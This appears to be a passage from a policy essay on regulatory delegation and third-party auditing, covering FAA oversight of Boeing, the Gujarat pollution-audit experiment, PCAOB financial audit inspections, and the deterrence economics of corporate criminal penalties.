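Both aircraft had flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a faulty reading activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

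The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had presented the software as a modest addition to an existing system, then made it considerably more powerful in 2016. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

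Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had also withheld information. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react much faster. Several unit members knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. (Boeing's concealment of information about MCAS later led to a criminal case.)

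Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not make unit members adequately independent.

Investigators disagreed about whether a different process would have prevented the crashes. House staff thought that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft might have led engineers to consider how MCAS interacted with other systems and with the crew. A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that doing so would not have produced a safer aircraft, but still wanted closer study of how design changes combine.

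A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities thought that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). But in this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

That seems right to me as a matter of logic, but it leaves a practical problem.

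 An agency has to learn which parts of a design deserve its attention, and for that the FAA depended largely on Boeing.

### New rules and undue pressure

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law limited delegation of findings about safety-critical design features until the FAA had verified the company's assumptions about how pilots would behave. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information of the kind missing for MCAS. It also required the FAA to approve new unit members at companies that design aircraft, reversing the change the inspector general had criticised in 2011. Interfering with unit members' work became subject to civil penalties under the law.

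The FAA and Boeing were slow to carry out the law. In September 2022 the FAA told companies to report allegations of interference, but Boeing did not start tracking the required details until more than nine months later. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had forwarded to the FAA. The FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days.

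Boeing notified the FAA faster after it updated its manual in June 2023, taking no more than seven days per case instead of almost six months. However, it still left out details that the FAA needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly, so the FAA had to ask for them in writing and wait.

It isn't clear how many of the 34 allegations were justified. A rise in reports can also be a good sign if employees have become more willing to speak up. But unit members who complain and hear nothing for a year have little reason to complain again.

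The 2020 law also required an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, with members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and manufacturers. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023. In February 2024, the panel reported that Boeing's ODA still allowed opportunities for retaliation, which affected how well unit members could do their work. Senator Maria Cantwell quoted this finding in a letter to the FAA published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

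### When the FAA did the final inspections itself

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, and had its own inspectors issue them instead. This removed one source of pressure, because the FAA made Boeing schedule inspections in advance. Previously, Boeing could present an aircraft to a unit member at any time, often with a delivery date approaching.

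Having FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing's own staff, certify each 737 MAX did not stop defective aircraft from leaving the factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Accident investigators found that Boeing workers had opened the plug during a repair, and a photograph showed it closed again without bolts in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, when only the FAA could issue its airworthiness certificate, so a government inspector had cleared it.

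A final inspection is a poor way to find this kind of defect, because interior panels cover the plug by then. The FAA also audited production, carrying out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when its rules required only 54. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone involves more than 6,800 processes, so even if each audit had covered a different one, they would have reached only about 4% in three years.

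FAA inspectors chose what to audit at Boeing based partly on their own experience and what was happening in the factory that day. They rarely visited outside the weekday first shift, although some tasks took place only at other times. The FAA did not keep a full list of the processes it had audited. It also did not ask for Boeing's data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework, which would have helped it decide what to audit.

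Auditors usually treated the violations they found as isolated. Of 107 violations related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classified only three as systemic. Boeing had to look for the root cause of a violation only if it was classified as systemic. Auditors classified one fault in the work instructions as isolated even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft.

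When a manufacturer or supplier starts making a part, it is supposed to inspect an early one against the design and fix the process if the part fails. The inspector general found that only one of seven Boeing 787 fuselage sections had a completed inspection of this kind, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed that the other inspections were incomplete. The section with the completed inspection was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not do this inspection until the 534th section it built. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections would have prevented the errors, but the inspections cost little compared with the rework, which contributed to losses of more than $5.8 billion.

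### Returning the authority to Boeing

In August 2023, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the same official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three from December 2020 to July 2023. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

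More issues per inspection could mean closer inspections rather than worse aircraft, but either way, the data did not show the improvement the official described. The managers behind the request did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for returning the authority. The door-plug accident happened before senior officials approved the request.

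In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the usual five, so that it could see whether the company improved. The FAA granted another three years from June 1, 2025, after finding improvements "in most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). One of the FAA's criteria for renewal was whether Boeing had policies against interference with unit members.

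The FAA had promised the inspector general that by September 30, 2025, it would set measurable criteria for returning the authority to issue certificates to Boeing. It began returning that authority on September 29. FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates on alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, which would free inspectors to watch assembly. The announcement cited a thorough review of production quality but listed no criteria.

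Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks, which allowed a better comparison than the FAA had in 2023 because the same factories produced the aircraft that each certified. FAA (2026) reported comparable findings over eight months whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. From July 20, 2026, Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

The result is encouraging, with two reservations. First, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks, which gave its unit members good reason to be careful and its managers good reason not to interfere with them, and those reasons may be weaker now. Second, two groups of inspectors can report similar findings because both miss the same defects. Both would probably miss a badly fitted door plug behind an interior panel, for example.

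### Problems of delegation and problems of supervision

Some of these failures arose because company employees acted for the government. A unit member who delays an aircraft may annoy the managers who control his career, a threat that an FAA inspector doesn't face. This conflict of interest may also explain why unit members who knew about the simulator test did not report it. With more staff, the FAA could have discovered such cases sooner, but the conflict would have remained.

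Other failures came from poor supervision. An inspector who reviews 9 people out of nearly 400 will know little about the rest, even if all of them are honest. Ending delegation would not have corrected the FAA's own production audits, which relied on government inspectors from the start. It also would not have helped in the case of the aircraft with the missing bolts.

Boeing withheld information about MCAS, and its unit members did not pass it on. Other information did reach the FAA, but not the engineers there who needed it. Companies can also influence tests that the government runs itself. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions when the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

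### The case for delegation

The FAA's main argument for delegation is the volume of work. In 2015 it had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers. At one manufacturer, designees made about 90% of the compliance determinations for a new design, which FAA staff would otherwise have had to make. In its reply to the 2015 audit, the FAA said that without ODA, aircraft production and repair "would be unacceptably delayed".

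Companies also know more about their products. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a blog post in favour of the 2026 decision, argues that the FAA could not reproduce Boeing's technical organisation. Some evidence suggests that insiders find more problems. Of nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance involving Boeing in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the company disclosed about 63% itself. However, Boeing could avoid penalties by disclosing, and a count of cases doesn't show who found the most serious ones.

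The FAA delegated work for decades while US aviation built up an excellent safety record. This suggests that delegation need not fail, though better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to the record. Delegation can also let public inspectors work where they are more useful. For example, they can see whether the bolts are there while a mechanic refits a door plug, which they probably can't do when signing the final certificate.

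### Whether required planning changes conduct

Aviation has no comparison group of manufacturers without delegation, so studies of pollution offer better evidence on whether companies change their conduct when the government requires them to examine themselves.

*Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied 14 state programmes from the early 1990s. Like the Massachusetts law, most required factories to make plans but did not require them to carry the plans out. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, Bennear compared the change in toxic releases at plants subject to these laws with the change at other plants. This design removes the effects of fixed differences between plants and of any trend that affected all of them.

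Releases fell by roughly 30% more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect seemed to last about six years. That pattern fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a duty to plan is enough when a company would benefit from changes it has not yet looked for. Once the company has made the profitable changes, another plan may achieve little.

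The study relied on plants' own reports of their releases. Plants stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount, so a small reduction can look like a fall to zero. Bennear (2008) later estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. States that adopted planning laws may also have differed in other ways, such as stricter enforcement. The results still suggest that required planning can reduce pollution, but the true effect may be smaller than 30%.

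### When companies keep their promises

The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations and took steps to prevent new ones. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, to examine which of them improved after promising to police themselves.

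Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to check themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had a poor compliance record or had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions. A company that makes such a promise to escape a penalty may lose interest once the penalty becomes unlikely.

The study can't fully separate the effect of surveillance from regulators' reasons for watching some facilities more than others. It also concerns air pollution, where regulators can often measure a facility's emissions. But it suggests that self-checking works best alongside public inspection, and that agencies should be most cautious about delegating to companies with bad records. Boeing faced 13 open investigations in 2015, and the FAA was supervising its unit members only lightly.

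### The skills a supervisor needs

Suppose a company's unit makes 10,000 findings a year, and each would take a government engineer ten hours. The agency would need 100,000 hours to make them all itself, but only 5,000 hours if it delegated them and rechecked a random 5%.

Suppose that 200 of the findings are wrong. The sample will include about ten of them. An engineer who recognises 80% of errors will catch eight, while one who recognises 20% will catch two. Both numbers are small compared with 200, so most of the benefit has to come from what the agency does next, such as working out why a finding was wrong, rechecking the same unit member's other work and looking for similar mistakes elsewhere. The FAA missed the chance to do this when it classified a fault in shared work instructions as isolated.

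Delegation saves the agency many hours, but the remaining work requires people who understand the technology well enough to disagree with the company's specialists. They also need time to investigate and the authority to stop a project. Such people are hard to train if the agency no longer does any of the work itself. This is one reason for the agency to keep making some findings of every important kind, including routine ones that the company could make faster.

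## Outside auditors paid by the company they audit

An agency that lacks the engineers to supervise a company's own staff can require the company to hire an outside auditor. The auditor has other clients, so one company's managers have less control over the auditor's future than Boeing's managers can have over a unit member's career. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can switch to another firm after an unfavorable report.

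Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10,000 in profit from keeping a client, and would lose $100,000 in future profit if the regulator took away its licence. If an honest report would lose it the client, a false one is more profitable on average unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. The regulator can raise that chance by checking the auditor's work. It can also remove the reason to lie by making sure the auditor's future income doesn't depend on the client.

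### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested both remedies in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

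The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and a plant that submitted no report risked closure.

The prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement, so its review of them was mostly a formality. Industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the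 board didn't follow them up.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random assignment, 233 plants came under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
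- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, at the same place in the plant, typically ten days later and without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the re-checks.

To calculate the pay, the researchers worked out for each pollutant

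d = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

and averaged d across the water measurements, across the air measurements, and then across the two results. A score of zero means that the auditor matched the re-checks on average, and a negative score means that it reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The formula has a weakness, because a reading that is too high can cancel out one that is too low.

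Because each auditor makes many visits, re-checking 20% of visits is likely to reach at least one visit by an auditor who regularly invents readings. An auditor who invents the readings for one visit has an 80% chance of escaping a re-check. If the auditor does this for ten visits, the chance of escaping every time is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

### False reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the college engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no reason to expect a check. The legal limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the limit, with 73% of all the plants between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% in that band. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that would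 pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

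About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the board punished violations, which left plants slightly over a limit with little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

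The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were real. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Those figures are tentative, and the costs exclude running pollution control equipment.

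### What the experiment can't show

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had no comparison group that year with only the other three changes. They also argue that some of the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody checks the work, and an auditor known for leniency still gets more business if plants can choose their auditors.

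The experiment lasted only two years, and the college engineers might have started colluding with auditors if it had run longer. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit, and the results suggest that under the old system those plants included some of the dirtiest.

The method also relies on repeatable measurements. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a roughly similar reading. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate or whether a bank's borrowers will repay, because these are matters of judgement. Paying auditors to agree with a re-checker in such cases could teach them to guess the re-checker's opinion.

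### Which factory auditors report violations

Audits of working conditions also involve considerable judgement. Many large brands require their suppliers' factories to follow a code of conduct, and they have auditors inspect the factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits by one large auditing firm, at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

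Nobody randomised who paid, so factories that buy their own audits may differ from other factories in ways besides payment. The study also counts only the violations that auditors reported, with no second inspection to show how many they missed. The result on payment nevertheless agrees with the result from Gujarat. The other results concern problems that would remain even if a central fund paid every auditor. Returning auditors, like resident inspectors, can grow too close to the managers, and they may recheck last year's problems and miss new ones.

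An audit can also miss obvious violations. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows that the standard prohibited.

### Financial audit after Enron

Investors rely on outside auditors to check the accounts of listed companies. The US energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its investors, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen stood to lose far more than the audit fee if Enron dropped it.

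American audit firms mostly reviewed one another until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, and it moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Three former SEC chairmen wanted a rule making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt one.

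Each company therefore still chooses and pays its auditor, but it can't choose who checks the auditor. A compulsory levy pays for most of the PCAOB's work. The SEC set the levy at $306 million for 2026 (SEC 2026). Public companies pay $280.3 million of that, and securities brokers and dealers pay the rest.

The PCAOB inspects the six largest audit firms every year and other auditors of listed companies at least once every three years. Inspectors review the files of some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few picked at random. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it before the board, and it can ask the SEC to review the final version. The board publishes its findings on deficient audits without delay, but it publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls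 only if the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. In March, the board released such criticisms of one firm (PCAOB, 2026).

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the board published in August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
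|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these figures don't measure the quality of all audits. PCAOB (2026) also cautions that a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. PCAOB reported a higher deficiency rate, 39%, for all the firms it inspected in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

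### Better audits or softer inspections

The combined rate for the first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. The earlier trend would have led to a rate between 14 and 17%, and the drop is too large to be due to chance in sampling. The board published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but not this one. It also dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, while this year's dates ranged from May 21 to July 22. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings.

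He admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Preliminary findings had also pointed to an improvement in 2025, before the board's new leadership took office. The rates at Grant Thornton and BDO fell sharply too, but better auditing and more lenient inspections of everyone would both have that effect. Having a second team of inspectors re-examine a sample of the same files could help settle the question.

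The PCAOB has lost political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, as chairman (SEC, 2026). The board's budget fell from about $400 million in 2025 to $362 million in 2026, and the board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the 2026 reduction as fiscal discipline and described the levy that funds the board as in effect a tax on companies.

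The new board's chair, Logothetis, also plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced plans to close its investor advocate's office.

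Other changes are meant to strengthen enforcement. In November the PCAOB created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The SEC is also setting up its own group to investigate auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may take over the PCAOB's leading role in discipline. The SEC could act more openly than the PCAOB, which has to keep its cases confidential until they are settled or decided. The SEC's chief accountant says that audit firms drag out PCAOB cases because of this confidentiality.

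### Four design choices and the staff they need

A government that relies on outside auditors has to decide who selects them, who pays them, who re-checks their work and who can disqualify them.

| Decision | Gujarat's new system | US financial audit | Public staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Random draw | Committee of the company's board | A few administrators, plus specialists to certify auditors |
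| Who pays | Central fund, at a fixed fee | The audited company | Staff who collect the money and know what a proper audit costs |
| Who re-checks | Independent engineering colleges | The PCAOB | Inspectors as skilled as the auditors, or staff to supervise hired ones |
| Who can disqualify | The pollution board | The PCAOB and the SEC | Investigators and lawyers |

A random draw is cheap to run but needs enough qualified auditors to draw from. A yearly draw would waste effort where an auditor takes a long time to learn the company's systems, as in a large financial audit or the work of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated companies. A fixed term of several years that the company can't cut short would keep the auditor's knowledge while removing the threat of dismissal. Changing some team members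 each year would reduce the familiarity problem that Short and colleagues found.

A central fund can pay auditors from a levy instead of taxpayers' money, but somebody has to set the fee. If the fee is below the cost of the work, auditors will cut corners, as they did in Gujarat. If a government body controls the fund, it can also put pressure on the auditors by cutting their budget.

Re-checking takes the most skilled staff. If Gujarat's system had covered all 473 plants, a 20% re-check would have meant about 280 visits a year, which four or five people could do at three working days each. Re-checks of complex work take far more work, and the vast majority of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections. PCAOB inspectors mainly review the auditor's file, which can show that the auditor did too little work but may not expose invented evidence. Gujarat's auditors filed complete reports, and only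 a second measurement showed that many of the numbers were false.

A regulator can't easily ban an auditor that nobody can replace. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value, and banning one firm would leave many large companies looking for an auditor among the other three. Regulators therefore need lesser penalties, such as fines or the suspension of individual partners. Where the regulator assigns the work itself, it can give a careless auditor fewer plants to audit the next year.

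## Whether criminal punishment deters companies and their managers

An audit has little effect on a company if a bad result has no consequences. A regulator can order repairs, suspend a licence or impose a civil fine. In the worst cases it can ask a prosecutor to bring criminal charges, in the hope that the threat of prosecution will also deter companies it never audits from breaking the law.

### When breaking the law pays

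The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version of his model, for a company that cares only about its average profit, a violation pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty. Suppose a company would gain $10 million by skipping safety tests. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty has to be at least $200 million to remove the profit. Five per cent is also the yearly chance of detection when an agency audits a tenth of its companies and misses half of the violations.

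But prosecutors drop some of the cases that inspectors find and lose others in court. If only 40% of detected cases end in conviction, the chance of punishment falls to 5% × 40%, or 2%, and the penalty has to rise to $500 million. Delay raises the required penalty further. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a fine due in eight years as worth 47% of its face value, so the fine would have to be about $1.07 billion to deter the company.

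Doubling the penalty has the same effect in this formula as doubling the chance of punishment, and it is much cheaper, because imposing a large fine takes a court about as much work as imposing a small one. This seems to imply that governments should use few inspectors and enormous fines. Becker noted that offenders who like taking risks are an exception, because they respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equivalent increase in the penalty.

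### British textile mills after 1833

A factory inspector described the same calculation more than a century before Becker. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. The government appointed four inspectors for roughly 3,000 mills and gave them a small staff of assistants. Courts could fine a mill owner between £1 and £20 per offence, and inspectors complained that magistrates often imposed fines near the minimum.

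Violations were also hard to prove. England and Wales had no civil registration of births until 1837, so a surgeon had to certify that a child looked old enough to work. An owner who held a certificate could claim to have believed it.

In 1856 Leonard Horner, one of the first factory inspectors, reported that many owners who worked people beyond the legal hours were counting on not being found out. They had also seen how little convicted owners paid, and knew they would still profit if an inspector caught them.

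Even so, the share of cotton workers under 13 fell from about 13% in 1835 to about 5% in 1838, a large drop given that there were only four inspectors and the fines were so small. Some of the drop may reflect overstated ages, since owners and parents had a new reason to exaggerate them. Machines were also replacing some of the children's work. But many owners apparently changed their conduct even though the formula implied they had little reason to.

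### Why penalties can't keep growing

A fine can't take more than everything a company owns, so raising it beyond that point has no further effect. If the company that skips its tests is worth $50 million, a $500 million fine can cost it only $50 million. At a 2% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $1 million, a tenth of what the company gains by skipping the tests. In fiscal year 2025, 23 of the 110 organisations sentenced could not pay their fine in full, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal body that collects data on sentences.

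Large companies can pay more, but a penalty that destroys one also hurts people who did nothing wrong. In 2002 a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The firm, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, soon gave up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

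Many serious offences also require proof that somebody knew about the violation or intended it. In a large company, an engineer may know that a test failed, a manager may know that the product shipped, and a lawyer may know the rule, without any of them knowing all three. American courts generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have let juries add together what different employees knew, but their combined knowledge doesn't show that any of them meant to break the law.

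Larger penalties can make convictions harder to get, because the company spends more on its defence and jurors may hesitate to ruin it. If doubling the fine from $500 million to $1 billion halves the conviction rate from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty stays at $200 million. A company that already faces ruin also has little to lose by destroying evidence.

Another weakness of the formula is that managers make the decision but shareholders pay the fine. Suppose a manager earns a $200,000 bonus for saving the company $10 million. The company has a 2% chance of conviction, and if it is convicted, the responsible manager has a 10% chance of being convicted too. The manager's chance of punishment is then 0.2%, so the punishment would have to cost the manager more than $100 million to outweigh the bonus. Hardly any manager could pay that. The main economic argument for prison is that it can punish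 people who can't pay, although the manager may have retired by the time a case comes to court.

### The Upper Big Branch mine

On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Federal inspectors had issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009. Massey contested many of the penalties, and a computer error kept the mine off a list of repeat violators that could face tougher treatment.

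Investigators later found that mine staff had recorded some hazards in internal production reports but left them out of the official safety book, which inspectors read. Staff had also warned people underground when inspectors arrived.

Prosecutors started with lower-ranking employees and worked upwards. The mine's security chief received three years in prison for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed. A superintendent received 21 months, and the president of another Massey subsidiary received 42 months. In December 2015, five years and eight months after the explosion, a jury convicted the former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. It acquitted him of more serious charges of misleading investors and regulators.

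Blankenship had left the company at the end of 2010. His offence was only a misdemeanour, and the judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The fine equalled about five days of his 2009 pay, which was about $17.8 million.

Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, agreed to pay $209 million to settle with prosecutors. Some of that cost fell on shareholders who had no stake in the mine when the violations took place.

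Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 12 in 2015. Most of that fall came before the jury convicted Blankenship, while the government was inspecting dangerous mines more aggressively and the industry was shrinking. The prosecutions may have helped, but the death figures can't show how much.

### When prior regulation works better

Another economist, Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared making companies pay for the harm they cause with regulating them in advance. He wrote mainly about private lawsuits, but much of his reasoning also applies to criminal fines after an accident. The choice depends on four conditions:

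- Whether the company could pay for all the harm. If it couldn't, regulation in advance has the advantage.
- Whether the company might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. This also favours regulation.
- Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. If the company does, it is better to let the company choose its precautions and make it pay for any harm.
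- What each system costs to run. Courts have work to do only when somebody brings a case, whereas a regulator has to supervise companies that will never cause harm, so this usually favours payment afterwards.

Suppose a chemical company has assets of $50 million and a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm. A safety system that costs $2 million a year would prevent the accident. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so society would gain from the system. But the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the system. If it has a 50% chance of escaping liability in court, its expected loss falls to $250,000. Raising the penalty would not change this, because a company found liable would already lose all its assets.

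The government could instead require the safety system and inspect 20% of such companies each year. A fine of just over $10 million for not having the system would then be enough, and the company could afford to pay it. The fine can be much smaller because inspectors can find that the system is missing before an accident happens.

Requiring a safety system works only if the regulator knows which one to require. If it doesn't, management-based regulation is one option. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both safety regulation and liability for harm, since regulators make mistakes about risk and companies sometimes escape paying for harm.

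### How many companies prosecutors reach

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports 110 organisational cases in fiscal year 2025, in a country with about six million employers. The total had fallen from 132 in 2016 to 80 in 2024, which *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, published by the campaign group Public Citizen, describes as the lowest on record. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in 30 years, or about 165 a year, according to The Federal Docket's *Sentencing Commission Releases Comprehensive Report on “Organizational Sentencing Guidelines”*. These counts leave out companies that settled with prosecutors without a conviction.

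Two-thirds of the organisations sentenced in 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 21 had 1,000 or more. All but nine pleaded guilty, so prosecutors rarely had to prove a case at trial.

The average fine was $38.3 million, but the median was $500,000. According to U.S. Sentencing Commission data, six money-laundering cases accounted for 55% of the total value of fines. Fines for air pollution totaled $525 million, but the median was $77,500. A fine of about $522 million on the truck maker Hino for emissions fraud seems to account for almost all of that total.

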